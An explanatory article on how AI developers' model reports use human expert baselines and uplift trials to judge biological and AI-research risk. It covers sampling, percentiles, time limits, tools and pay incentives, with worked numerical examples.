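# How frontier model reports describe human expert baselines and uplift trials

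## What human baselines and uplift trials measure

A model report, also called a system card or model card, is the document that an AI developer publishes with a new model to describe how it tested the model. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all publish them for their frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. A typical report gives the model's scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks, and some reports also describe experiments with people. Developers cite these results when they argue that a model is safe enough to release, or that it needs stronger safeguards first. Much of the testing concerns biology, because developers worry that a model could help someone with little training make a biological weapon.

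A benchmark score is hard to interpret without a comparison, such as human scores on the same test. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for reporting such tests, gives the example of a model that scores 60%. A reader cannot tell from that score alone how much real-world risk the model poses. On the Virology Capabilities Test, a widely used benchmark of hard questions about laboratory problems, expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own sub-fields, according to *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025). A model that scored 60% on that test would have nearly three times the experts' score. On an easy multiple-choice test, science undergraduates might also reach 60%, and the model's score would then be unremarkable.

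### The model alone, and people with the model

Model reports contain two kinds of human comparison. A human baseline is the score of a group of people on the same test as the model, so it compares the model alone with people alone. An uplift trial measures how much access to a model changes people's performance on a task. The treatment group may use the model, while the control group works without it, usually with ordinary internet access. Researchers normally assign people to the groups at random so that, apart from chance, the groups differ only in their access to the model.

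An invented example shows both designs. A developer's model correctly answers 30 of 50 test questions (60%) about why laboratory experiments fail. Ten biologists with doctorates average 45% on the same test. This is the human baseline, and the model scores 15 percentage points above it. The developer then recruits 40 novices, people with little or no training in the field (each study sets its own cut-off). The 20 in the control group use the internet and average 30%, while the 20 in the treatment group use both the internet and the model and average 45%. The difference is again 15 percentage points. The uplift ratio is the treatment group's average divided by the control group's, or 45 / 30 = 1.5.

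Neither result can substitute for the other. The novices reached only 45% with a model that scores 60% by itself. Something similar seems to be common, as McCaslin and colleagues interviewed several researchers who had seen treatment groups use the AI less than expected. Conversely, a weaker model that scored 40%, below the biologists' score, might still have raised the novices' average.

Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) uses both designs. It first compares Claude models with experts on the Virology Capabilities Test, where Claude went from below the expert baseline to comfortably above it within a year. It then describes trials in which participants had up to two days to write a plan for a hypothetical weapons project. The control group had basic internet resources, and the treatment group also had a version of Claude without safeguards.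 Biodefence experts graded the plans and gave much higher scores to the people who had used the Claude 4 models. The expert comparison tests what the model knows, while the trials give evidence about whether a non-expert can get that knowledge out of the model and use it, at least in a written plan.

The two kinds of comparison can give different results. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, define uplift as how much the model increases a person's capability beyond what they could achieve with public tools alone. Their study at Amazon covered the chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear domains. Expert reviewers sometimes rated the instructions in model-assisted plans as equal to an expert's, but the study confirmed a material uplift in only one of the four domains.

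Baselines are cheaper than uplift trials because a developer can measure people once and compare every later model with the same score, whereas an uplift trial needs new participants for each new model. One of the 16 researchers whom Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed about running such trials for *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* made this complaint. Habit also contributes to the preference for baselines. In *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026) object that the field tends to equate success with outperforming people on existing tasks and neglects how well people and models work together.

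The terms are less settled than the trial designs. Paskov and colleagues use "control" for the comparison group inside a trial and "baseline" for a reference point that allows comparison across studies or over time, but other writers also call a control group's score a baseline. Paskov and colleagues note that "uplift" is a slightly unfortunate word, since some trials find that access to AI does not improve performance. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), OpenAI has also used it for the improvement from one model version to the next, which involves no human participants. Two trials that report uplift in the ordinary sense may still have measured it differently, one with a written test and the other with laboratory work. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, warns against comparing such estimates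 directly.

### How developers use the results

Most large developers have a safety framework, a published policy on what they will do if a model becomes dangerous. Most of the 12 companies' policies compared in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describe capability levels that would pose severe risks, and the companies compare test results with these levels. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) rules out deploying a model that reaches the "High" level until the company has sufficiently minimised the associated risks. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* pairs "early warning evaluations" with an "alert threshold", a result suggesting that a model may be getting close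 to a critical level.

The levels are descriptions in words, such as the ability to give significant help to people with a basic technical background who want to build a weapon. No test score corresponds exactly to such a description. A developer therefore needs a decision threshold, a result on a particular test or trial at which it will treat the model as more dangerous. Many of these thresholds come from human comparisons. The developer in the invented example might pick the biologists' 45%, or an uplift ratio of 2.

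A score below the human baseline can support a stronger conclusion than a score above it. If a multiple-choice test about laboratory problems is much easier than guiding somebody through real laboratory work, a model that does badly on the test would presumably do badly at the real work too, so a score below the human level helps to rule the capability out. McCaslin and colleagues illustrate this in a specimen passage for model reports. Its fictional developer registers in advance that a score below 60%, the level of science undergraduates, would be strong evidence against expert-level troubleshooting ability, while a score of 60% or more would be only weak evidence for it and would call for further tests. Ho and Berg likewise find low scores on real biology benchmarks reassuring and high scores highly ambiguous, because question-and-answer tests leave out so much of what makes the real work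 difficult.

Developers have responded to that ambiguity by adding safeguards before they had proof of danger. Anthropic applied stricter protections as a precaution when it released Claude Opus 4 in 2025. It had not shown that the model could help people with basic scientific training develop weapons, but it could no longer confidently rule this out. In June 2025, OpenAI said in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* that it was already putting safeguards in place while it invested in laboratory trials with novices on harmless tasks.

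Ruling out a capability has since become harder. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) describes how models passed documented expert baselines on a growing set of well-specified tasks between 2023 and 2026, and developers can't rule out a capability with a test that every new model passes. Anthropic faced much the same difficulty with a different capability, the automation of AI research. In a February 2026 entry on the page for its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, it judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but added that the judgment required assessments "more subjective than we would like". This difficulty is part of the reason for the interest in uplift trials, which can use harder and more realistic tasks than a benchmark.

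McCaslin and colleagues and Gupta and colleagues both want developers to fix thresholds before they see results. Otherwise, a developer who knows that the uplift ratio was 1.5 can find a reason to set the cut-off at 2. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) tested a laboratory protocol with volunteers and concluded that formal hypothesis tests make no sense for uplift studies, which should instead describe how AI changes people's behaviour. It argues this partly on the grounds that nobody currently faces a "go/no-go" decision that depends on such a study. That premise is hard to reconcile with the frameworks above, under which a developer must decide whether to add safeguards or hold a model back. Still, a record of what participants did with the model would help to explain a surprising result, whatever the threshold was.

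### Which way the errors run

Flaws in these studies often bias the results in a predictable direction. If the ten biologists who averaged 45% received a small flat fee and hurried through the test, their score understates what biologists can do. With a full day and a bonus for correct answers, they might have averaged 65%. The model's 60% would then be 5 points below the experts instead of 15 points above. McCaslin and colleagues conclude that a human group that lacks time, tools or motivation produces an artificially low baseline, which may lead the developer to overstate the risk. Unusually strong experts would raise the baseline, which may lead the developer to understate it.

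The most awkward problem in an uplift trial is that people in the control group may secretly use AI. A participant in a drug trial cannot easily obtain the experimental drug, as a researcher interviewed by Paskov and colleagues pointed out, but anybody can open a chatbot at home. This makes the model look less dangerous, even though it helps people as much as before. Suppose five of the twenty people in the control group use AI and score 45%, like the treatment group, while the other fifteen score 30%. The control average rises from 30% to (15 × 30 + 5 × 45) / 20 = 33.75%, so the measured difference shrinks from 15 points to about 11, and the uplift ratio falls from 1.5 to 1.33. If ten people cheat, the ratio falls to 1.2.

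Small trials can miss a real effect even if everybody follows the rules. Anthropic ran a laboratory pilot in 2024 with eight participants and saw no evidence of uplift. With four people in each group, one participant in the Claude group who has a bad week and scores 40 points below their usual level lowers that group's average by 10 points, which would hide two thirds of the 15-point effect in the example. The people without Claude also did surprisingly well on the fairly basic tasks, so there was little room for the model to help. Anthropic said that the pilot was not strong evidence either way. Chance can also exaggerate an effect in a small trial, but the more likely mistake in a safety setting is to conclude that there is no danger because a trial found no significant difference.

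McCaslin and colleagues and Ho and Berg describe further flaws:

| Flaw in the study | What it does to the result | The model looks |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards make the model refuse questions during the test | Lowers the score of the model, or of the treatment group | Less dangerous than it could be if someone bypassed them |
| Participants do not know how to use the AI well | Lowers the treatment group's score | Less dangerous |
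| People in the two groups share what they learn | Raises the control group's score | Less dangerous |
| The trial is much shorter than a real attempt, or participants are less determined | Leaves out what a persistent person could achieve with the model | Less dangerous |
| Only the treatment group gets AI training, and the training also teaches the subject | Raises the treatment group's score | More dangerous |
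| The task is simpler than the real one, or the laboratory supplies equipment that an attacker would lack | Makes success with the model easier than it would be outside | More dangerous |

One study can have several of these flaws, and the size of each is usually unknown. A trial with untrained participants and a very simple task might err in either direction, so the details of a study matter as much as its headline number.

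### Study quality and reporting quality

A reader can correct for a flaw, at least roughly, only if the developer discloses it. Suppose the developer in the example reports only that the model scored 60% and experts averaged 45%. Those experts could be the hurried biologists, whose score makes the model look too strong, or a group who had every advantage and still scored lower than the model. Poor documentation can make a model look more or less dangerous than it is, and the reader cannot tell which.

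Such gaps are common in AI research. *HumanVQA* (2026) audits 101 benchmarks for models that interpret images. Of these, 49 came with a human baseline, but only one of the 49 source papers stated a time limit for the test-takers. Model reports have the same problem with uplift trials, according to a researcher whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed: "Did they have a day to do the task? A week?"

A well-reported study can still be a bad one. McCaslin and colleagues say that a model report could meet their whole standard even if its tests were highly flawed, as long as outsiders had enough information to see the flaws. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* makes a similar distinction. Four of its five principles concern whether a trial's conclusions hold up, for instance whether the model caused the difference and whether the task measured the right skill.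 The fifth concerns whether other people can see what the researchers did and check it. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), a laboratory trial with 153 novices, does well on the fifth principle because it openly reports that the trial was underpowered, meaning too likely to miss a real effect.

A study can also be careful but reported in too little detail for outsiders to check, as may well be true of Anthropic's planning trial for Claude Opus 4. Ho and Berg could not work out from the model report where the trial's uplift thresholds came from or what range of scores was possible. Developers have a legitimate reason to withhold some things, because a detailed grading scheme for weapons plans could help an attacker. Ho and Berg accept this but doubt that it explains every omission, since knowing the highest possible score on a test would not help anyone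 build a weapon.

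## Who the experts were and how many were tested

The ten biologists in the invented example all had doctorates, but biology ranges from field ecology to protein chemistry, and someone can earn a doctorate in it without ever growing a virus. McCaslin and colleagues point out that in some model reports, developers claim a score "above human average" without defining the humans' expertise. Claiming that a model beat "experts" is only slightly more precise, and the claim is even weaker if the developer tested very few of them.

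### What "expert" can mean

The loosest definition of an expert is anyone with a doctorate in a broad field and some laboratory experience. A stricter one requires experience with the exact technique in the question. People who have used a technique for years have tacit knowledge, practical know-how that is rarely written down, such as which step tends to fail without visible signs. Experts can also be defined by how well they perform against others in the same labour market, regardless of qualifications.

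The definition of "expert" can reverse a result. Suppose a test covers four laboratory techniques equally, and each expert has used only one of them. The experts answer 70% of the questions correctly on their own technique and 25% on the other three, so each averages (70 + 3 × 25) / 4, or about 36%, on the whole test. A model that scores 48% on every technique beats every expert overall, but is 22 points behind the specialist on each technique. Which comparison matters depends on the threat. A novice who knows no specialists might get more help from this model than from a randomly chosen biologist, while a well-funded group that could hire a specialist for each step would gain much less from it.

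Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview reports how outside specialists rated the model's help with weapons scenarios on a scale from 0 to 4. A rating of 1 corresponds to a junior specialist with one or two years of experience, 3 to a knowledgeable specialist, and 4 to a world-leading expert. The median rating was 2, meaning that the model's help saves an expert meaningful time. Two biology experts gave the model a 3, and nobody gave it a 4.

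An expert's exact field may matter less when they have a model to help them. Anthropic's September 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a planning exercise in which five teams of biologists and language-model experts designed a defence against an engineered crop disease. Two teams had specialists in plant disease and three had general microbiologists. The specialist teams scored slightly higher, but the best generalist team beat one of them on every measure. With only five teams, these results are weak evidence at most.

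### How recruitment skews a sample

Developers can't draw experts at random because nobody keeps a list of every biologist with the right experience, so they test the people they can reach. If all ten biologists came from one university laboratory, they would have learned the same protocols from the same supervisor and would tend to know the same answers. The baseline would be too high if the laboratory specialised in the techniques on the test, and perhaps too low if it did not.

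Other ways of recruiting experts also bias the sample. A contractor that supplies experts for paid online work will mostly find people with spare time, so busy senior researchers may be missing. Referrals bring in colleagues who resemble the person who recommended them. Asking for "the best virologist you know" would raise the baseline.

Recruiting experts from only a few sources also makes a sample less informative than its size suggests. Statisticians use the intraclass correlation to measure how much members of the same group resemble each other. It is 0 if colleagues are no more alike than strangers and 1 if they all get the same score. When n people come in groups of m, with a correlation of ρ, they provide about as much information as n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent people. With a hypothetical correlation of 0.3, twelve experts from three laboratories, four from each, provide about as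 much information as 12 / 1.9, or roughly six, independent experts. If all twelve come from one laboratory, adding a hundred more from there would only give a better estimate of that laboratory's average.

### Three baselines from developers' reports

OpenAI and Anthropic disclose some of this information for their own baselines, but not all of it:

| Baseline | People | Qualifications | Recruitment | Human score used |
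|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtocolQA Open-Ended (OpenAI) | 19 | Doctorate and over one year of laboratory work; fields missing | Missing | 54%, as the 80th percentile |
| TroubleshootingBench (OpenAI) | 12 | Doctorate; fields missing | Missing | 36.4%, as the 80th percentile |
| RNA prediction and design (Anthropic with Dyno Therapeutics) | 57 | "Leading edge" of the US labour market; degrees and experience missing | Tested by Dyno since 2018; selection missing | 75th percentile and best person; values missing from the text |

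The 80th percentile is the score that 80% of a group fall below.

ProtocolQA is a set of multiple-choice questions from FutureHouse, a research organisation. Each question describes a common published protocol with a serious error added and the failed result, then asks for a fix. OpenAI rewrote 108 of the questions to require written answers. This made the test harder, so human scores on the original version would have set too high a bar, and OpenAI tested its own group of scientists instead. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), they needed a doctorate and "over one year" of laboratory experience. The second requirement adds very little, because most people with an experimental doctorate have spent several years in a laboratory. It probably excludes only those who did their doctorate mainly at a computer. Astra scored 41.4%, or 45.4% when OpenAI counted the model's refusals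 as correct answers. Both scores are below the 54% threshold.

OpenAI wanted TroubleshootingBench to use protocols that no model could have found online, so scientists with doctorates in virology, genetics, microbiology or protein engineering wrote out procedures they had personally used and then introduced realistic mistakes. The benchmark has 52 protocols with three questions each, or 156 questions in total. The 12 people who took the test were "independent PhD experts", which presumably means that they had not written the questions. They scored 36.4%, while Astra scored 48.4%, or 63.5% with refusals counted as correct. OpenAI does not say whether each person answered every question or only those in their own field, which is an important gap for a test of hands-on knowledge. If protein engineers had to answer the virology questions, the 36.4% could arise in much the same way as the 36%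 in the example of the four techniques.

Anthropic defines expertise by performance in its comparison. Dyno Therapeutics, a company that uses AI to engineer gene therapies, gives participants a small set of RNA sequences with measurements of how well each functions. They must predict the measurements for other sequences and design new ones that function as well as possible. Anthropic describes the 57 participants as "drawn from the leading edge of the US ML-bio labor market", meaning people who apply machine learning to biology.

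Anthropic also calls the 57 participants "human candidates", which suggests that Dyno used the task to assess job applicants, although Anthropic does not say so. Applicants have a strong reason to do well, probably stronger than a small fee would provide. However, a pool of applicants can include weak candidates the company rejected, and it leaves out people who were happy in other jobs. Participants in 2018 also had older methods than participants in 2026. The 75th percentile of this group may therefore differ from the 75th percentile of the labour market or of its top experts.

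The cards that the two companies published in September 2026 still used all three baselines. OpenAI had already listed both of its tests in the GPT-5.2 card of December 2025. It is now considering retiring TroubleshootingBench because the test may be approaching saturation, the point at which it no longer separates strong models. Anthropic has added measures to the RNA task that better distinguish recent models, but it applies the human benchmarks only to the original measures.

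### Average, 80th percentile or best person

The same group of experts can yield very different baselines. In a hypothetical group of twelve experts who score 18, 22, 25, 28, 30, 31, 33, 35, 38, 44, 52 and 60%, the mean is 34.7%, the median is 32% and the top score is 60%. The 80th percentile, by one common definition, is the third-highest score, 44%. A model that scored 40% would be above the average expert but below the 80th percentile, and a developer could truthfully report either comparison.

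With so few people, an 80th percentile depends on one or two people's scores. Statistical programs calculate it with different formulas, most of which blend the third-best score with a neighbouring one. For these twelve scores, the results range from about 43% to 47%, so a model that scored 45% could be above or below the threshold. The percentile also depends heavily on who accepted the invitation. If the top two had declined and been replaced by two people who scored 30%, the third-best score would have fallen from 44% to 35%, while the mean would have fallen by only about four points.

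On the Virology Capabilities Test, OpenAI now uses a baseline of 31%, its estimate of the 80th percentile of the virologists tested, while Anthropic uses the same virologists' average, 22.1%. A high percentile is reasonable if the question is whether a model matches strong experts rather than typical ones, but it also means a model must score higher before it triggers concern.

The label on a summary figure can change too. In May 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) called 54% on ProtocolQA the "consensus expert baseline". By July, the GPT-5.6 card was calling the same figure "80th-percentile expert performance", again with 19 scientists. These are different quantities. For another test, OpenAI explains "consensus" as treating the most common expert response to each question as correct, which sounds like a score for the whole group. Groups can do much better than their members.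 If 19 people each have a 60% chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, and their errors are independent, the majority will be right about 81% of the time. It would be quite a coincidence if 54% were both the group's score and the 80th percentile, and OpenAI does not explain the new label.

The label affects how Astra's result looks. If 54% is the 80th percentile, the average scientist presumably scored lower. How much lower depends on the standard deviation, a measure of how far scores typically lie from the mean, which OpenAI does not give. In a bell-shaped distribution, the 80th percentile is 0.84 standard deviations above the mean. A standard deviation of 15 points would put the average scientist at about 41%. One of 11 points, roughly what the published virology scores imply, would put the average at about 45%. Astra scored 41.4% and 45.4%. It fell short of the threshold, as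 OpenAI says, but on these assumptions it was about level with the average scientist in the group.

The top scorer's result is a particularly unstable baseline because it tends to rise with the number of people tested. If biologists average 45% with a standard deviation of 15 points, the best of ten will score about 68% on average, and the best of forty about 77%. A developer could raise this baseline by about nine points just by recruiting more people of the same ability.

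For the RNA task, Anthropic compared Claude Mythos Preview with both the 75th percentile and the best of 57 people. It gave the model eight attempts and took the mean. That mean was above the 75th percentile on both prediction and design, and above the 90th on prediction, but it did not exceed the best person on either. Anthropic concluded that the model could "match the top performers in the US labor market" on a comparable task. This is true if "top performers" means the top quarter, which is 14 of the 57 people, but the model only came close to the very best. In September, one of eight attempts by Mythos 5.1 beat the best person on prediction, Anthropic reports. But a person's best score would also be higher with eight attempts than with one.

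### How much a small sample can be off

Even a well-recruited group is a sample, so another ten biologists would have produced a different average. The standard error of the mean measures how much such averages typically vary. It equals s / √n, where s is the standard deviation of the individual scores and n is the number of people. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated so that it would contain the true average in 95% of repeated studies. It extends about two standard errors on either side of the sample mean, and slightly further in small samples.

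Suppose the ten biologists' scores in the invented example have a standard deviation of 15 points. The standard error is then 15 / √10 = 4.7 points. The multiplier for ten people is 2.26, so the interval is about plus or minus 11 points. Quadrupling the group to 40 biologists halves the standard error to 2.4 points, and with a multiplier of 2.02 the interval is about plus or minus 5 points.

| Biologists' average | Interval with 10 people | Interval with 40 people | Is the model's 60% above the interval? |
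|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 34% to 56% | 40% to 50% | Yes, with either group |
| 52% | 41% to 63% | 47% to 57% | Only with 40 people |

Ten people are therefore enough to support the original claim that the model exceeds the average biologist. They would not have been enough if they had averaged 52%, even though the model would still have been 8 points ahead.

The calculation so far treats the model's 60% as exact. That is reasonable if the claim concerns only these 50 questions and the model would score the same every time. If the claim is about laboratory problems in general, the questions are also a sample, and the standard error of the model's score is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 50), or 6.9 points. If the two scores are independent, the standard error of their difference is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors, √(6.9² + 4.7²), or 8.4 points. The 15-point lead then has an interval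 of roughly plus or minus 17 points and could be due to chance. This interval is somewhat too wide, because the biologists and the model answered the same questions and probably found many of the same ones hard. A developer with the full results could get a narrower interval by comparing the scores question by question.

For bell-shaped scores, the standard error of an 80th percentile is about 1.4 times that of the mean. If the standard deviation on TroubleshootingBench was between 11 and 15 points, the 80th percentile score of 36.4%, based on 12 people, has a margin of error of roughly 9 to 12 points either way. Astra's lead was 12 points without the adjustment for refusals, which is borderline, and 27 points with it, which is well outside the margin.

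Another check requires no assumption about the shape of the distribution. If a model beats all 12 people, it has probably beaten the 80th percentile of the population they came from. The chance that all 12 came from the lower 80% of that population is 0.8¹², or about 7%, so the confidence is 93%. A developer would need 14 people to reach 95%. OpenAI reports only the 80th percentile of its 12 experts, so readers cannot tell whether Astra beat all of them.

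However, Astra certainly outscored the average of these 12 people on these 156 questions. If the third-best person scored 36.4%, the nine people below them scored no more than that, so the group's average could not exceed 47% even if the top two had perfect scores. Astra would probably also beat the average of other biologists with doctorates, if OpenAI did not recruit an unusually weak group. OpenAI does not report a score for people who have used each protocol themselves, so no confidence interval can extend the claim to them.

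## Time limits, tools and incentives for baseline participants

Developers rewrite prompts, provide tools such as web search, and let a model attempt a question several times to get its best score. Researchers call this elicitation. People need it as much as models do, because they score below their ability when they lack time, tools or motivation. McCaslin and colleagues therefore want model reports to describe how developers elicited both human and model performance.

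The procedure for collecting answers can also shift a human score. In *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), experienced researchers judged which of two AI safety research proposals was better. They discussed their disagreements before revising their scores, and the benchmark keeps only judgments in which they reported strong confidence. Human agreement on these pairs is an estimated 77%, against 60% for the model Fable 5. Researchers who judged alone, in one pass, would probably have agreed less often, which would have narrowed the 17-point gap. But the confidence filter also removes the closest calls, which presumably helps the model too.

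### Hours allowed

RE-Bench is the clearest case of a time limit deciding how AI models compare with human experts. The benchmark, which METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, published in November 2024, has seven open-ended machine-learning tasks, such as making a training script run faster without changing what it does. Wijk, Lin and colleagues (2024) gave the tasks to human experts and to AI agents, which are models that run code and work through a task in many steps. With two hours per task, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were narrowly ahead. With 32 hours in total across several attempts, the experts scored twice as high as the best agent. A developer that set a two-hour limit could therefore have truthfully reported that its model performed far above expert level.

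*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), a benchmark of AI research tasks that allows 40 hours of computing time, found that older models often stalled after their first solution. Newer models make better use of the later hours. After hour 30, 43% of Fable 5.1 runs still improved their score, compared with 21% of GPT-5 runs. A longer limit may therefore favour people less than it did in 2024.

In November 2026, METR published a much larger comparison, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which updated its estimates of AI time horizons. A model's time horizon is how long humans take to do tasks that the model completes in half its attempts. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but models remained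 weaker at tasks that require judgment than at coding.

METR gives people and models the same tasks and uses the time people need to measure each task's difficulty, not to compare their speed with the models'. The November update added tasks estimated to take people much longer, and some open-ended tasks that cannot be scored by time. In one of these, models designed new evaluations for METR, and METR's staff did not consider any of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, Newsroom America reports.

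### The human times behind METR's time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced the time horizon. They model the chance that an AI agent completes a task as

1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

where t is the time people take, h is the agent's time horizon, and β describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half. Human time enters the formula only through the ratio t / h. If people had taken twice as long on every task, every agent's time horizon would have doubled, even though no agent had done anything differently. Slow people therefore make models look better. The doubling time would stay the same, because every horizon would shift by the same factor.

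METR hires contractors who work professionally in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity to do the tasks. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, they have about five years of relevant experience on average, and most attended one of the world's top 100 universities. They generally work with the same instructions and tools as the agents. But they are new to each task, and in 50 recordings that Kwa and colleagues reviewed, they spent over a quarter of their time reminding themselves of relevant information. Maintainers of METR's own code fixed problems in it 5 to 18 times faster than the contractors did. One fix took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81 minutes. A two-hour time horizon therefore means two hours of work for a contractor new to the task, and an experienced employee might finish the same work in far less time.

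METR leaves failed attempts out of its task times. Suppose five people try a task. Three finish, in 2, 3 and 4.5 hours, and two give up after 6 hours. METR would take the geometric mean of the three successful times, which is 3 hours. If the other two would have needed at least 6 hours each, the geometric mean for all five people would be at least about 4 hours. METR excludes failures because some people fail out of boredom or lack of the right expertise, which has little to do with how hard the task is for a model. But people failed more than half of their attempts on many of the longer tasks. Kwa and colleagues think the recorded times for these tasks may be too short, which would make the models look weaker than they are.

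METR (2026), in a January note on the method's limits, and ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, estimated what some other choices would have done:

| METR's choice | Alternative | Effect of the alternative on time horizons |
|---|---|---|
| Contractors new to the code | People who maintain the code | Much shorter |
| Skilled professionals | Top engineers, such as staff at AI companies | Shorter, by an unknown amount |
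| Leave out failed attempts | Count them as signs of a longer task | 28% to 47% longer |
| Geometric mean of times | Ordinary average | About 25% longer |

In ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, the doubling time changed by less than 10% whatever the choice. The trend is therefore much more reliable than any single model's time horizon. It may be less reliable if METR had stronger people on the harder tasks. Their times would make long tasks look shorter than they are for a typical professional. This would understate the newest models' time horizons the most, because those depend largely on long tasks.

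The longest tasks also have the weakest human data. In January, METR acknowledged that most of its longer tasks had only estimates, not human timings. Timings are expensive. Having two people attempt each of fifty 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of work and cost about $380,000 at $119 an hour. In May 2026, METR warned that time horizons above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. The tasks METR added in November are longer still, and at least some of their human times are also estimates.

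In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that tasks hardly get more difficult for AI between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. This may be partly because, on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, METR's contractors spent 25% to 75% of their time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer. A recorded time of 10 minutes could therefore include anywhere from 2.5 to 7.5 minutes of actual work.

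### Tools and the 2.3-fold figure

Better tools usually raise a human score. Giving people and models the same tools may not make a comparison fair, because a researcher who writes code slowly gets less out of a powerful computer than a model does. Jaffe and Sherburn wanted to measure only how well a model designs experiments and draws conclusions from them, so they avoid this problem by having the same AI agent do all the coding. In each of TasteVal's eight tasks, the model or the human expert describes an experiment in words. The coding agent, which runs on Claude Opus 4.8, then writes the code, runs it on a single H100 (a data-centre chip) and reports the results. Nobody tells the agent whether it is working for a person or a model.

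The 24 experts had research experience directly related to their tasks and had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Before starting, each spent 4 to 16 paid hours reading about the field and writing a short literature review, with only a rough idea of what the task would be. They then had 40 hours of computing time and 120 hours of elapsed time, the same limits as the models. They could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results. An average attempt cost $9,123, with the expert's time at $119 an hour, which suggests about 75 hours of paid work. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the baseline.

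The 2.3-fold figure is a compute multiplier, which compares how much computing time the expert and the model need to reach the same score. Two attempts rarely end with equal scores, so Jaffe and Sherburn take the final score of the weaker attempt and find when the stronger one first reached it. They then divide the expert's time by the model's, counting the full 40-hour budget for the weaker attempt. If the model needed 20 hours to reach the expert's final score, its multiplier is 40 / 20 = 2. If the model finished with a score that the expert had reached after 10 hours, its multiplier is 10 / 40 = 0.25. Each model makes six attempts per task, and they take the geometric mean over the attempts and then over the tasks. For three tasks with multipliers of 8, 2 and 0.5, the geometric mean is 2, while the ordinary average is 3.5.

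Comparing the newest models directly with experts ignores how far a model gets beyond the expert's best score, so Jaffe and Sherburn first compare these models with an earlier one, Claude Opus 5.0, and then convert the result into human terms. For example, if a new model needed half as much computing time as Opus 5.0, and Opus 5.0 had a multiplier of 1.15 against the experts, the new model's multiplier would be 2 × 1.15 = 2.3. The measured multiplier for Claude Opus 5.5, the best model tested, was also 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. It beat the best expert attempts, but the margin could be small or very large.

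A large multiplier can also come from a small difference in scores. Suppose an expert reaches a score of 95 after 10 hours and needs another 30 hours to reach 100. A model that reaches 100 after 10 hours has a multiplier of 4, although it was only 5 points ahead of the expert at 10 hours. This may help explain why the multiplier of the best models has doubled every 3 months since December 2025, while their final scores relative to the experts have doubled only every 14.6 months.

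The tasks also provide a quick and accurate score for each attempted solution, which researchers at AI companies often lack. Jaffe and Sherburn withheld this score from two models on four of the tasks. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, though with so few tasks the drop could be due to chance. The experts always had the score, so it is unclear whether their performance would have dropped as much without it.

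Although Opus 5.5 and the experts had equal computing time, an average attempt by the model cost $282, about a thirtieth as much as an expert's. The model might have done even better with a budget closer to the experts'.

### Flat pay and bonuses

Hourly pay gives people no financial reason to check their answers, and on a timed task it rewards them for working slowly. A flat fee for the whole test rewards them for finishing early. A bonus for each correct answer rewards care if it is large enough. Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *Pay Enough or Don't Pay at All*, gave students 50 reasoning questions and the same fee for taking part. Students offered no bonus averaged 28.4 correct answers. Those offered a tiny bonus per correct answer averaged about 23, and those offered ten times as much averaged 34.7. Tripling the larger bonus made no difference.

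The rise from 28.4 to 34.7 correct answers out of 50 is about 13 percentage points. If a good bonus raised the scores of the ten biologists in the invented example by the same amount, their average would go from 45% to about 58%, and the model's lead would shrink from 15 points to about 2. Experts may respond less than students, because many would try hard on a test in their own field anyway. But a developer that assumes this still needs to tell readers what it paid.

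METR paid its contractors bonuses for completing a task and for being faster than others. This encouraged them to work quickly, but also to guess or give up when a task looked hard. Suppose a contractor has a 20% chance of earning a $300 bonus on an eight-hour task. The expected bonus is $60, or $7.50 an hour. An 80% chance of a $50 bonus on a one-hour task is worth $40 an hour, so the contractor can expect to earn more by abandoning the long task and looking for a short one.

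Kwa and colleagues calculated a time horizon for the contractors. They expected about eight hours, because METR paid people for up to eight hours per task, but the result was only about 1.5 hours. They consider this artificially low and blame the payment scheme for many of the failures. Anyone who used 1.5 hours as the human level would conclude far too early that models had overtaken people.

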